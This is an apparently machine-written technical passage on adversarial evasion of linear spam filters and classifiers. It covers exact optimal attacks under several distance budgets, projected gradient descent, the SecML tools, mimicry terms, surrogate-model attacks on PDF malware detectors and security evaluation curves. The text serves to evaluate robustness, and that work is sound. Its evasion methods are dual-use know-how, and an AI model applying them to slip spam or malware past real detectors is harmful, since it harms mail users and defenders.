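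The box also determines how many features the attack changes. Without it, the best ℓ1 attack always changes a single feature. Croce and Hein calculate that with random pixel values, random weights and an ℓ1 budget of 12, the best attack changes about 25 pixels on average, since a pixel can move about half its range before reaching a bound. With binary word features, each useful change uses exactly 1 unit of the budget, so the best attack with a budget of 12 changes 12 words.

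The exchange argument extends to Nelson and colleagues' weighted distance, Σcᵢ|δᵢ|. The attacker ranks features by |wᵢ|/cᵢ, the number of points removed per unit of weighted distance. Doubling cᵢ for "free" halves its ratio to 1.0, so the attacker changes "meeting" first, with a ratio of 1.8, and the evasion with the smallest weighted distance leaves "free" unchanged. The proof assumes that features can change by small amounts. If each edit is all-or-nothing and edits use different amounts of the budget, the attacker faces a knapsack problem, and the greedy choice can waste part of the budget.

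### Sharing out an ℓ2 budget

An ℓ2 budget rewards spreading the change, so the attacker moves all the useful features at once. Each moves in proportion to its weight until it reaches a bound and stops there:

δᵢ = −λwᵢ, cut off at the bounds of feature i.

The same multiplier λ applies to every feature. The attacker chooses it so that the whole change has length d_max.

We can prove this is optimal by replacing the budget with a penalty and minimizing w·δ + ‖δ‖²/(2λ) inside the box. Each feature contributes a separate parabola, wᵢδᵢ + δᵢ²/(2λ), with its minimum at −λwᵢ. If that point lies outside the feature's range, the nearest bound is the best allowed value. We then choose the λ for which the solution has length d_max. Any other allowed change within the budget has a penalty no larger than the solution's, but its penalized total can't be lower, so its w·δ can't be lower either.

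No simple formula gives λ, because it depends on which features have reached their bounds. But a larger λ never makes the change shorter, so the attacker can find λ by bisection, or repeatedly halving an interval. For the six-word filter with an ℓ2 budget of 1.2, a λ of 0 gives no change and a λ of 1 gives a change that is too long. The midpoint, 0.5, gives a length of 1.38, which is still too long. Next, 0.25 gives 0.85, which is too short, and 0.375 gives 1.16. The search converges to λ = 0.400. At that value, "free" and "prize" have fallen to zero, "meeting" has risen to 0.72, and the score is −2.37.

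Finding the best change without a box and then clipping it at the bounds can leave part of the budget unused. With the same budget, this method gives a score of −2.14. Clipping "free" and "prize" shortens the change to 1.12, and the attacker doesn't use the remainder on other words. Hein and Andriushchenko note that the main attacks on image classifiers at the time handled the box by clipping, and give exact methods for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

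Hein and Andriushchenko's methods find the shortest evading change instead of the lowest score, but for ℓ2 the solution has the same form. As λ grows, the change follows a single path through the box. An attacker with a fixed budget stops when the change reaches length d_max, and one seeking the minimum distance stops when the score reaches zero. Their ℓ2 method replaces bisection with sorting. It lists the values of λ at which features hit their bounds, finds the two between which the score reaches zero, and solves for λ there. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of features, so the method is practical for a vocabulary of 100,000 words.

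In the six-word filter, the score reaches zero at λ = 0.144, before the first feature, "free", hits a bound at λ = 0.3. The box therefore leaves the minimum ℓ2 distance at 0.488.

### The ℓ∞ and ℓ0 solutions

An ℓ∞ budget limits each feature separately, so the attacker moves each one by d_max or by its room, whichever is smaller, and the score falls by Σ|wᵢ| min(d_max, rᵢ). The budget and the feature ranges are both boxes, so their overlap is also a box. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), a paper on verifying neural networks, notes in a proof that a weighted sum over a box is lowest when each variable with a positive coefficient is at its lower bound and each with a negative coefficient is at its upper bound. Clipping features to their ranges still gives the optimum here, because a feature that stops early leaves no budget for the others to use. To find the minimum distance, the attacker raises d_max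 until the fall in score equals g(x⁰).

An ℓ0 budget limits only the number of features changed, so the attacker moves each chosen feature all the way to its bound, which lowers the score by |wᵢ|rᵢ. With k changes allowed, the attacker picks the k features with the largest |wᵢ|rᵢ. This simple selection rule makes the problem easy to solve even though the set of allowed changes isn't convex.

The ℓ0 ranking can differ from the ℓ1 ranking. "Free" has the largest weight in the six-word filter, but its value can fall by only 0.6, which lowers the score by 1.2. "Meeting" can rise by 1, which lowers the score by 1.8. This is the best single change, and it is enough to evade the filter. The bounds are needed because without them one feature could move indefinitely and the score would have no minimum.

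For binary features, room is either 1 or 0, and the ℓ0 and ℓ1 rankings agree. The attacker flips the features with the largest absolute weights among those whose flip lowers the score. This finds the exact optimum on a linear classifier because each flip changes the score by the same amount regardless of which other features have been flipped. Biggio and colleagues' chapter on SVMs gives a similar rule for discrete features: at each step, change the feature with the largest absolute gradient for which the change is possible. On a nonlinear classifier, the attacker has to recompute the gradient after each flip and may still miss the best combination.

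### The six-word filter under each constraint

The additions-only constraint needs no new method. It sets the room of every spam word to zero, and the attacker applies the same procedures to the three ham words. The minimum evasion distances for the spam message are then:

| Constraint | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No box | 0.825 | 0.488 | 0.220 | 1 |
| Every feature from 0 to 1 | 0.850 | 0.488 | 0.220 | 1 |
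| Additions only, up to 1 | 0.917 | 0.743 | 0.471 | 1 |

Forbidding removals raises the ℓ1 distance by only 8%, because "meeting" is nearly as good a feature to change as "free" and can be increased a lot. The ℓ2 distance rises by 52% and the ℓ∞ distance more than doubles, because those attacks rely on changing all six features together and the constraint rules out changing three of them.

When every feature can take any value between 0 and 1, an attack with a budget of 0.5 succeeds under ℓ2 but fails under ℓ1. The best ℓ2 attack brings the score to −0.04. The best ℓ1 attack lowers "free" by 0.5, which leaves the score at 0.65. The smallest ℓ2 change that reaches the boundary has an ℓ1 norm of 1.08, more than twice the budget.

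An attack that is optimal for one distance is generally not optimal for another. The ℓ∞ attack moves all six features by 0.22, which is an ℓ2 distance of 0.54, or 10% more than necessary. The choice of distance therefore affects comparisons between published attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared their method with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount, as the ℓ∞ solution does. On one digit-recognition network, the sign method needed changes five times as large as theirs in ℓ2 distance. They attributed this to its single coarse step, but some of the gap must come from using ℓ2 to measure a change suited to ℓ∞.

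### What an iterative method adds

A single linear filter with a standard budget doesn't require an iterative attack, because sorting the weights or bisecting on one multiplier solves the problem. But each distance needed its own derivation, and a new constraint may need another. For example, neither solution works as it stands if an evaluator wants to limit a change to 2 in ℓ1 and 1 in ℓ2 at the same time. Projected gradient descent needs only a gradient and a way to return to the feasible set, so one program can handle many constraints. It also works on a nonlinear SVM or a neural network if the evaluator replaces w with that model's gradient.

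The exact solutions are also useful as steps in attacks on nonlinear models. DeepFool replaces the classifier with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to that approximation's boundary using the ℓ2 formula above, and repeats until the label changes. This tends to end exactly on the boundary, so the attack then lengthens the total change by 2%. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) builds on the box-constrained version, projecting points onto a flat boundary while keeping every feature within its range.

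The evaluator can also use the exact optimum to test the iterative program, by running the program on a linear classifier and comparing its final score with the optimum. A higher score means the program stopped too early or can't reach part of the feasible set, and a lower score means it violated a constraint.

Croce and Hein found a fault of this kind in two earlier ℓ1 attacks on images. After each step, the attacks brought the point back within the ℓ1 budget without accounting for the allowed pixel range, then clipped it to that range. The result always satisfied both constraints but often left some of the budget unused, so the attacks couldn't easily reach parts of the feasible set. Correcting the fault made the attacks stronger in almost every case, and Croce and Hein conclude that earlier work had overestimated how robust its classifiers were.

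The same mistake can happen in a single step on the six-word filter. With an ℓ1 budget of 0.9, an attacker who ignores the box lowers "free" by 0.9 and then clips it back to zero. The score is then 0.45, so the evaluator records the message as safe at this budget. The exact attack stops lowering "free" at zero, uses the remaining 0.3 on "meeting", and reaches a score of −0.09.

On a neural network, the evaluator has no exact optimum to compare against, so they can't tell a weak attack from a robust classifier. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples* reports that attacks on networks sometimes drastically overestimate the minimum distance. Testing the code on a linear filter first catches errors in constraints and step sizes, but it can't show whether the attack will get stuck in a flat region of a nonlinear score.

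## How projected gradient descent finds the attack

Mathematicians analyzed projected gradient descent (PGD) in the 1960s as a general way to minimize a function under constraints, and Biggio and colleagues adapted it to evasion. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start at the original vector, x = x⁰.
2. Compute the gradient of g at x, divide it by its length, and move x a distance t in the opposite direction.
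3. If x is now outside the feasible set, replace it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
4. Compare the new score with the previous one. If it changed by more than a small tolerance, go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise, return x.

Programs usually also limit the number of steps.

In the six-word filter example, the attack has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and uses steps of length 0.2. The gradient of the score is w everywhere and has length 3.38, so each step lowers the score by 0.68 until a full step would exceed the budget.

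| Step | Distance before projection | Distance after | "free" | "meeting" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.04 |

The third step reaches a score of −0.38 but ends 0.6 from the original message, which exceeds the budget of 0.5. The projection multiplies every change by 0.5/0.6, and the score rises to −0.04. The fourth step moves out along the same line, the projection returns it to the same point, and the program stops. That point is the exact optimum for this budget. No feature reached a bound, so the box constraint had no effect.

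### Returning to the feasible set

"Nearest" in the third step means nearest in Euclidean distance, whichever norm defines the budget. For an ℓ2 budget, the nearest point lies on the straight line back to x⁰, so the program rescales the change to length d_max. For a box, it clips each feature to its bounds. An ℓ∞ budget is a box around x⁰, so the program clips there too.

An ℓ1 budget needs soft thresholding. The program subtracts the same amount θ from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than θ to zero. Suppose a step has changed three words by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the budget is 0.5. With θ = 0.2, the changes become 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 0.5. Halving all three would also meet the budget, but it would move the point a Euclidean distance of 0.32, compared with 0.30 for thresholding.

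To find θ, the program sorts the sizes of the changes from largest to smallest, u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ …, and finds the largest k for which

k·u_k > u₁ + … + u_k − d_max.

It then sets θ = (u₁ + … + u_k − d_max)/k. In the example, k = 2, so θ = (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2. Biggio and Demontis, in *Source code for secml.optim.constraints.c_constraint_l1*, credit this method to a 2008 paper by Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and Chandra. They say their version easily handles millions of features, far more than any email vocabulary contains.

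A real attack has to satisfy both the budget and the box. The simplest approach is to apply the two projections one after the other, and in either order the result satisfies both constraints if x⁰ lies in the box. Clipping after the budget projection can only move a feature closer to its original value, so the distance can't grow. If clipping comes first, the budget projection then rescales or thresholds features back towards their original values, which are within bounds, so no feature leaves its range. The result is no longer guaranteed to satisfy both constraints if x⁰ lies outside the box, as when "meeting" occurs 120 times in a message but the evaluator has capped counts at 100.

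The result is feasible but usually isn't the nearest feasible point. Suppose the ℓ2 budget is 1 and "free" can fall by only 0.6, but a step has lowered "free" by 0.9 and raised "meeting" by 0.9.

| Method | "free" falls by | "meeting" rises by | Length of change | Distance moved by projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale, then clip | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.357 |
| Clip, then rescale | 0.55 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.352 |
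| Exact projection | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.316 |

The exact projection also rescales and then clips, but its scaling factor gives the change length 1 after clipping instead of before. Bisection finds the factor, as it does for the exact optimum. An ℓ1 budget works the same way, with a θ that brings the total to d_max after clipping. Croce and Hein made this correction to the ℓ1 attacks on images.

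Repeating the steps corrects much of the error. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.2, the best possible score on the six-word filter is −2.37. With steps of length 0.2 and rescaling before clipping, the attack reaches −2.14 on the sixth step, the same score as clipping the unconstrained optimum once. The next three steps reach −2.25, −2.29 and −2.31, and the score then settles at −2.32. Steps of length 0.02 bring it to −2.37, to two decimal places. With the exact projection, the attack converges to the optimum at any step size.

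### Steps for sparse text

A plain gradient step changes every word that has a nonzero weight. In the 100,000-word filter from the previous section, where every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, a step of length 0.2 moves every feature by about 0.0006. Clipping returns the absent spam words to zero, but tens of thousands of ham words keep tiny positive values. These values make the sparse vector dense, and they can't match a real email because an email can't contain a fraction of a word.

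Soft thresholding removes most of these small changes, but slowly. On the six-word filter with an ℓ1 budget of 0.5, the best attack lowers "free" by 0.5 and leaves the other words alone. If the program takes plain gradient steps of length 0.2 and projects onto the ℓ1 budget, the first step changes all six words. The projection cuts this to four words after the second step, three after the fifth, two after the eleventh, and "free" alone after the 43rd. The last reduction takes longest because "meeting" has nearly as large a weight as "free", so its change shrinks by only about 0.006 per step.

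A step that suits the budget is faster. Under an ℓ1 budget, such a step changes only the feature with the largest absolute gradient. Three such steps, of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, take "free" to the same point. The program skips features that have reached a bound, so on a linear filter it reproduces the greedy attack. Biggio and colleagues saw this in their PDF experiments, where the attack kept adding the same keyword, usually /Linearized, until it reached the cap.

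If several features are nearly tied, a program can change a few of them in one step. This saves gradient computations on a nonlinear model but not on a linear filter.

### Moving between whole-number vectors

Gradient steps give binary features and word counts values that no message can have, and rounding them at the end can exceed the distance budget. In a binary version of the toy spam message, with "free", "prize" and "click" set to 1, the score is 3.5. Suppose the attacker may change two words, which is an ℓ2 budget of √2. The continuous attack lowers the score to −1.28 by changing all six features partway. Rounding the result to zeros and ones removes "free" and "prize" and adds "meeting" and "project", which makes four changes when the budget allows two.

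Biggio and colleagues instead move from one allowed vector to a neighboring one, much as the exact method for binary features does, and accept a change only if it lowers the score. The binary attack evades the filter with two changes. It first removes "free", which lowers the score to 1.5, and then adds "meeting", which lowers it to −0.3.

Checking that the score falls matters for nonlinear classifiers, where changing a feature by a whole unit can overshoot a minimum even though the gradient points the right way. An attacker could avoid gradients by scoring every neighbor, but with 100,000 binary features that takes 100,000 evaluations per step.

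### SecML and SecML-Torch

SecML, the Python library behind the Android tutorial cited earlier, implements both kinds of step. It accepts scikit-learn classifiers, and *secml* (2019) describes how the library chains preprocessing to a classifier and computes the gradient through both. An evaluator can therefore attack word counts even if the filter divides each count vector by its length, although the score is then no longer linear in the counts.

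The plain solver follows the numbered steps above, except that it multiplies the step size by the gradient without first dividing the gradient by its length (Biggio and Demontis, *Source code for secml.optim.optimizers.c_optimizer_pgd*). It projects onto the budget, then clips to the box, and returns the best point it has found.

A second solver chooses the length of each step with a bisection line search. The search fixes a direction, tries an initial step, doubles or halves it depending on the result, and stops at a set resolution. Under an ℓ1 budget, the solver in Biggio's *Source code for secml.optim.optimizers.c_optimizer_pgd_ls* moves one feature at a time and skips those already at a bound. With a budget of 0.9 on the six-word filter, two searches can reach the exact optimum of −0.09. Under an ℓ2 budget, the search moves all the features together. If the features and the resolution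 are whole numbers, it stays on whole-number vectors.

| Setting | Name in the code | Default, plain solver | Default, line search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance budget | dmax | 0 | 0 |
| Feature bounds | lb, ub | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Step size, or finest resolution | eta | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Stopping tolerance | eps | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Maximum steps | max_iter | 200 | 1,000 |

These defaults are only starting points. SecML's tutorial *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning models* attacks a nonlinear SVM with two features, using a step size of 0.3, an ℓ2 budget of 0.4 and a limit of 100 steps. Both solvers evade the classifier, but the line-search solver computes the gradient 6 times, compared with 39 for the plain solver.

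In *Source code for secml.adv.attacks.evasion.c_attack_evasion_pgd_ls*, Biggio, Demontis and Melis document a default distance budget of 1, but the code sets it to 0. A user who forgets to choose a budget gets every message back unchanged and might conclude that the filter is perfectly secure.

The successor, SecML-Torch, now at version 1.4, runs attacks on models written in PyTorch, a library for neural networks. To test a linear SVM trained in scikit-learn, the evaluator can copy w and b into a one-layer PyTorch model. SecML-Torch implements PGD and two minimum-norm attacks, FMN and DDN, and can also run attacks from two other libraries, Foolbox and Adversarial Library.

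SecML-Torch's PGD works with ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, and the user sets the number of steps and the step size. The library's *secmlt.adv.evasion package* lists the lower and upper bounds as single numbers that apply to every feature. SecML accepts a separate bound for each feature, which is how it enforces the additions-only constraint. Enforcing that constraint in SecML-Torch requires some custom code, which the library's modular design allows.

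SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.optimization.constraints* includes a projection for each norm, a mask that confines values to chosen features, and a function that rounds features to permitted values. The ℓ0 projection keeps the largest changes and sets the rest to zero. The ℓ2 projection in version 1.2.2 has an error that affects budgets below 1. If the change is longer than the budget but no longer than 1, the code multiplies it by the budget instead of scaling its length down to the budget. With a budget of 0.5, a change of length 0.6 shrinks to 0.3 instead of 0.5. With this error, the third step of the run at the start of this section would end with a score of 0.64, and the filter would still block the message.

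### How a weak attack makes a filter look safe

The evaluator can check any evading vector PGD finds by computing its score and its distance from the original. If PGD finds none, the evaluator can't tell from the output whether no such vector exists or the search went wrong.

The search may reach its step limit before it finds the optimum. Suppose an evaluator uses SecML's plain solver with its default step settings to minimize g for the 100,000-word filter. The message scores 1.65, the ℓ2 budget is 1, and about half the features are ham words whose values can rise. Each step raises each of these values by 0.00001, so 200 steps raise each by 0.002. Together, these changes lower the score by only about 1 point. The attack ends at a score of about 0.65, compared with the exact optimum of −0.59, and uses less than half its budget.

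Small steps can also trigger the stopping rule. If we divide the six-word filter's weights and bias by 25, it still labels every message the same way, but its score changes 25 times less for the same edit. The steps are also 25 times shorter, because the solver multiplies the step size by the gradient. The first default step therefore lowers the score by only about 0.00002, below the tolerance of 0.0001, so the solver reports a flat region and returns the original message. Dividing the gradient by its length keeps the steps from shrinking, but the tolerance still has to suit the scale of the scores.

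A misprint can stop the attack just as early. As printed, the algorithm in the 2013 paper stops when the new score minus the old score is less than a small positive number. Any step that lowers the score makes this difference negative, so code that follows the line literally stops after its first successful step. The intended test presumably uses the absolute difference.

Saturation can occur when the attacker minimizes a probability instead of a score. For a logistic regression filter, the gradient of the spam probability p is p(1 − p)w. At a score of 1.65, p(1 − p) is 0.14, and the attack can proceed. At a score of 20, it is about 0.000000002, and 32-bit arithmetic may round p to exactly 1, which makes the gradient zero. The gradient then gives no direction to move in, even though the message may be close to the boundary in feature space. Minimizing the score g avoids this problem because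 the gradient of g is always w.

Biggio and colleagues encountered flat regions in their PDF experiments. Their neural networks seemed much harder to evade than their SVMs, and they found that for most malicious files the descent stopped after a few steps because the gradient was nearly zero. The networks' output passed through the same S-shaped function that logistic regression uses, so saturation at the output probably contributed.

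Such failures have produced misleading results in published work. Biggio (2022) reports in the lecture slides *Evasion Attacks / Adversarial Examples* that Pintor and colleagues repaired the attacks on four defended neural networks and repeated the evaluations. They measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still labels correctly under attack.

| Repair to the attack | Original robust accuracy | After repair |
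|---|---|---|
| Fixed the code, then changed the loss function | 58% | 6% |
| Changed the loss function | 94% | 0% |
| Fixed the code, then tuned the settings | 38% | 9% |
| Adapted the attack to the defense | 35% | 0% |

Two implementations of PGD can give different results even with the same settings. SecML-Torch's tutorial attacks an image classifier on five pictures. The library's own PGD and Adversarial Library's version succeeded on all five, while Foolbox's succeeded on four. When the attack had to make the model label each picture "dog", the first two again succeeded on all five, but Foolbox's succeeded on only one. Five pictures are too few to rank the implementations, but an evaluator who ran only Foolbox's would have thought the model safer than it was.

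On a linear filter, comparing the attack's result with the exact optimum reveals all these errors. On other models, the evaluator can at least repeat the attack with more steps, different step sizes and a second program. If the score falls further, the first run hadn't reached the minimum. Some attacks adjust the step size automatically. AutoPGD, for example, halves it when the loss stops improving.

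### Kernel SVMs and the mimicry term

An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel can defeat a correctly programmed descent. Its score is

g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b,

where the xᵢ are training messages with labels yᵢ, and training sets the multipliers αᵢ. Each training message raises or lowers the score mainly in its own neighborhood, and a larger γ makes that neighborhood smaller. An attacker can therefore lower the score by moving away from known spam without getting any closer to known ham.

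An example with one feature shows this. Suppose the training data has one spam message at 0 and one ham message at 3, both multipliers are 1, and b is 0. The boundary is at 1.5 for any γ. The attacker starts at −0.2, just beyond the spam message. If γ is 0.1, the ham message still affects the score there, so the descent moves right and crosses the boundary. If γ is 1, the ham message has a negligible effect at that distance, so the nearby spam message determines the gradient and the descent moves left. The score approaches zero but never becomes negative, so the attack fails even though the two classifiers label every point identically.

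Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, measured how often descent succeeds, counting an attack as successful if the label changed within 30 steps. On Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features, descent changed the label from spam to ham for 41.8% of the spam at γ = 0.2, but only 13.3% at γ = 100. The classifier's accuracy was about 91% in both cases. The drop was steeper for handwritten digits. Attacks that tried to turn a 3 into a 4 succeeded every time at γ = 0.01 and 5.3% of the time at γ = 0.5. Against linear SVMs, descent succeeded on every digit in all six pairings they tested.

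Han and Rubinstein recommend choosing γ carefully as a defense against gradient descent, but their own second attack suggests that this gives little protection. With ten digit classes, an SVM with γ = 0.5 resisted plain descent about 76% of the time. They then minimized the ratio of the top class's score to the runner-up's, which pushes the input towards another class as well as away from its own. This attack succeeded every time with similar total changes, so plain descent had missed evading inputs that were within reach. The ratio is useless against a spam filter, because with two classes one score is the negative of the other and the ratio never changes. It is therefore unclear how much of the apparent security in the Spambase results is real.

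Biggio and colleagues had already proposed a remedy that does work with two classes. They add a mimicry term, which rewards the attacker for approaching known ham:

minimize g(x) − (β/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n ham messages the attacker has collected. Each contributes almost 1 when x is close to it and almost 0 when x is far away. The bandwidth h sets how far each message's influence extends, and β sets the weight of the sum relative to the classifier's score. In the one-feature example with γ = 1 and h = 1, any β above about 9.4 reverses the first step. The attack then moves right, past the spam message and across the boundary.

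The strength of the pull depends on β/(nh), so β has to grow with n and h. In the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues used the 50 nearest legitimate files (n = 50) and a bandwidth of 10 (h = 10), and they set β to 500, equal to nh. The term substantially raised the success rate against an RBF SVM, and for the neural networks it was often the only term that gave the descent a direction.

The mimicry term made the attack worse against linear SVMs. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade detection without the term, but the attacker often needed more with it, because imitating legitimate files pulls the attack away from the direction given by w, which is already the best one. An experiment with a linear SVM and handwritten digits shows the same effect. Plain descent quickly got a 3 classified as a 7, although the result hardly resembled a 7. With the mimicry term, the score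 fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

Biggio's slides describe starting the descent from a point in the target class, a simpler alternative that needs no density estimate. SecML does this as a second attempt after the first run. It takes the lowest-scoring sample from the attacker's own data and projects it onto the budget around x⁰. If the projected point scores lower than the first result, the solver starts again from the sample and keeps the better outcome. For a linear filter, a correctly converged first run already reaches the lowest score the constraints allow, so a second start can't improve on it.

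## Measuring attack success against the budget

To judge a filter, the evaluator attacks every spam message in a test set at a series of budgets and plots the results as a security evaluation curve. The horizontal axis shows the distance budget d_max, and the vertical axis shows either the filter's performance or the attack's success rate. The value at a budget of zero is the ordinary test result. Biggio and colleagues consider a classifier more secure if its performance declines more gradually as the budget grows.

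### What the vertical axis measures

Researchers plot several different quantities, and the same attack can produce different percentages depending on which one they choose.

| Quantity | Messages it covers | With no attack | When every message evades |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate | all test spam | ordinary false-negative rate | 100% |
| Success rate | spam caught before the attack | 0% | 100% |
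| Detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate | all test spam, with the threshold set on ham | ordinary detection rate | 0% |
| Partial area under the ROC curve | all test spam and ham | at most the width of the range | depends on how far the scores fall |

The false-negative rate includes spam that the filter would have missed anyway, but the success rate leaves it out. If FN₀ is the false-negative rate without an attack and S(d) is the success rate at budget d, then

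FN(d) = FN₀ + (1 − FN₀) · S(d).

Papers define "success rate" differently. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that many papers, but not all, count an attack as successful only if the classifier labeled the original input correctly. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) define the success rate in *AttackBench* as one minus the accuracy under attack, which is the false-negative rate when measured on spam alone.

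To measure the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, the evaluator first sets the threshold so that the filter blocks, say, 1% of ham. The attack doesn't alter ham, so this threshold gives the same false-positive rate at every budget. Fixing this rate also makes comparisons between filters fairer, because a filter can catch more altered spam by blocking more mail of every kind.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. Spam researchers often measure only the partial area under the curve where the false-positive rate is between 0 and 10%, since no operator would accept a filter that blocks more ham than that. This area covers many thresholds at once. Its largest possible value is 0.1, and random guessing gives 0.005. Dividing the area by 0.1 gives the average detection rate over the range. Suppose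 a filter detects 60% of spam at false-positive rates up to 2%, 80% from there to 5%, and 90% from there to 10%. The area is 0.012 + 0.024 + 0.045 = 0.081, so the average detection rate is 81%.

This measure requires a maximum-confidence attack, because a slightly lower threshold catches everything that a minimum-distance attack produces. If the original threshold blocked 0.5% of ham, the partial area after a minimum-distance attack would be about 0.095, even though every spam message evaded the original threshold. With a linear filter, the lowest-scoring vector within the budget doesn't depend on the threshold, so one attack per budget gives the whole ROC curve.

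### The curve as a distribution of distances

An evaluator can plot attack success against budget for a linear filter without running an attack at each budget. The success rate at budget d is the share of caught messages whose minimum evasion distance is below d, so the curve is the cumulative distribution of those distances.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) define the "robustness curve" in the same way for classifiers in general in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. For neural networks they can only bound the curve from below, because exact distances take too long to compute and an attack may not find the smallest change that evades the classifier. For a linear filter, the formulas for the exact optimum give the exact curve.

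Suppose a filter's weights have a Euclidean length of 3.38, as in the six-word filter, and no feature reaches a bound during the attack. Each message's ℓ2 distance is then its score divided by 3.38. Ten spam messages have these scores:

| Score | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.65 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance | already missed | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 1.01 |

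The filter catches nine of them before the attack. Counting the distances below each budget gives the curve:

| ℓ2 budget | Caught messages that evade | Success rate | False-negative rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 9 | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3 of 9 | 33% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 6 of 9 | 67% | 70% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 8 of 9 | 89% | 90% | 10% |

The curve is a step function with one step per message. It is flat between budgets of 0.77 and 1.01 because no message has a distance in that range.

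*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proves that for a linear classifier with unbounded features, changing the norm only rescales the curve along the distance axis. Each message's distance to the decision boundary is its score divided by the dual norm of w, so the distances under two norms differ by the same factor for every message. With the six-word filter's weights, budgets of 0.5 in ℓ2, 0.845 in ℓ1 and 0.225 in ℓ∞ each lower the score by 1.69 points, so the same six messages evade the filter. When feature bounds limit the attack, the factor varies from message to message and the curves can have different shapes.

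Changing the threshold also shifts the curve. If the operator lowers it from 0 to −0.3, the filter catches all ten messages before the attack, and each has to lose another 0.3 points to evade it. The false-negative rate falls from 40% to 30% at a budget of 0.25 and from 70% to 50% at a budget of 0.5, but stays at 90% at a budget of 1.0. The weights don't change, but the filter now also flags as spam any ham that scores between −0.3 and 0.

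### Why one budget can mislead

A success rate at a single budget is one point on the curve, and two filters' curves can cross. Suppose half the spam that one filter catches has a distance of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, while all the spam that a second filter catches has a distance of 0.5. At a budget of 0.3, the attack succeeds on 50% of the first filter's spam and none of the second's. At 0.7, it succeeds on 50% of the first filter's spam and all of the second's. The average distance is 0.5 for both filters, so comparing averages would not reveal this difference.

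Risse and colleagues found such crossings among published image classifiers. They compared, among others, a network trained on attacked images with one trained to minimize a bound on its worst-case loss. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, the network trained on attacked images had the lower error under attack, 38% against 43%. Its error was higher than the other network's at 4/255 (68% against 57%) and at 8/255 (92% against 73%). Researchers commonly use budgets in this range for these images. Yet of 22 papers on robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget, and only five gave results for a wide range.

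A full curve can also show whether training targeted a single budget. On two of the image datasets Risse and colleagues tested, the curve changed slope at about the training budget. They suggest that training may have pushed the decision boundary just beyond that distance from the data without making the classifier much more robust at larger budgets.

Which of two linear filters is harder to evade can also depend on the norm. Suppose one filter gives a single ham word a weight of −1, the other gives four ham words −0.6 each, and all other weights are negligible. A spam message scores 1 on both. Under ℓ1, its distance is 1 from the first filter's boundary and 1.67 from the second's, so the second filter is harder to evade. Under ℓ2, the distances are 1 and 0.83, so the first is harder to evade. Regularizers influence how training spreads the weights, so evaluators who compare them need a curve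 for each norm they care about.

### PDF malware and surrogate classifiers

Biggio and colleagues (2013) plotted security evaluation curves for detectors of malicious PDF files. The problem has the same structure as an additions-only attack on word counts, though the data aren't text. The ℓ1 budget is the number of keywords added.

Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious files from the Contagio collection and 500 legitimate files from the web. They made five random splits of these into 500 training and 500 test files, and averaged the results. Each training set supplied about 100 keywords. They fixed the false-positive rate at 0.5% and measured the false-negative rate for budgets from 0 to 50.

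An attacker who knew the weights almost always evaded the linear SVM after 5 to 10 keyword additions, regardless of the SVM's training constant C. These additions were mostly copies of one keyword. Repeating a keyword would not work against a detector that only recorded whether each keyword was present. SVMs with an RBF kernel were harder to evade.

Each test set contained about 250 legitimate files, so the 0.5% threshold depends on only one or two of them, and a single unusual file could move it noticeably. Averaging over five splits reduces this noise. The remaining noise is unlikely to change the main result, since the linear SVM failed almost completely at a small fraction of the largest budget.

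Biggio and colleagues then repeated the attack with limited knowledge, using surrogates trained on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on. They labeled these files with the target's predictions. For the surrogate SVMs, they set C to 100, which heavily penalizes disagreement with those labels. They trained five surrogates per target, computed the attacks on them and tested the resulting vectors on the target.

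These attacks evaded the target only slightly less often than attacks that used its real weights. True labels worked about as well as the target's verdicts, because the target labelled almost every file correctly. Biggio and colleagues point out in their 2014 chapter on SVMs that an attacker can get a spam filter's verdicts by opening an email account that the filter protects.

The 100 surrogate files and the files under attack all came from the test set. A surrogate may therefore have been trained on some of the files it was later used to disguise, which may have helped the attacker.

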